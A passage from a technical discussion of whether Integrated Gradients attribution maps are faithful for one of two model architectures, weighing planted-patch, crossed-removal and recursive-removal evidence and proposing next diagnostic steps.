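C's maps lower the accuracy of both architectures, so T doesn't recover from every removal. T's maps do no better than random on either. This alone wouldn't prove that T's maps are wrong, because T might rely on features that both architectures can replace. The planted patch makes that unlikely, since IG missed it on T even though no other feature could replace it. The recursive removal results are also evidence against that explanation.

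IG's maps of T are unfaithful, probably because IG doesn't suit this architecture. A team with little computing power could reasonably stop using them after the planted-patch test, but it still wouldn't know which part of T causes the failure. To find out, it could change one component at a time, as Rao and colleagues did with batch normalization, and check whether IG then finds the patch.

The results would be hardest to interpret if IG found the patch on T, the crossed result still followed T's maps, and recursive removal stayed flat. IG might then handle strong features well and weak ones badly, or the slices might be too coarse to remove the substitutes. The team would next try fainter patches and smaller slices. Until the results agreed, the team should report that the faithfulness of T's maps is unknown.
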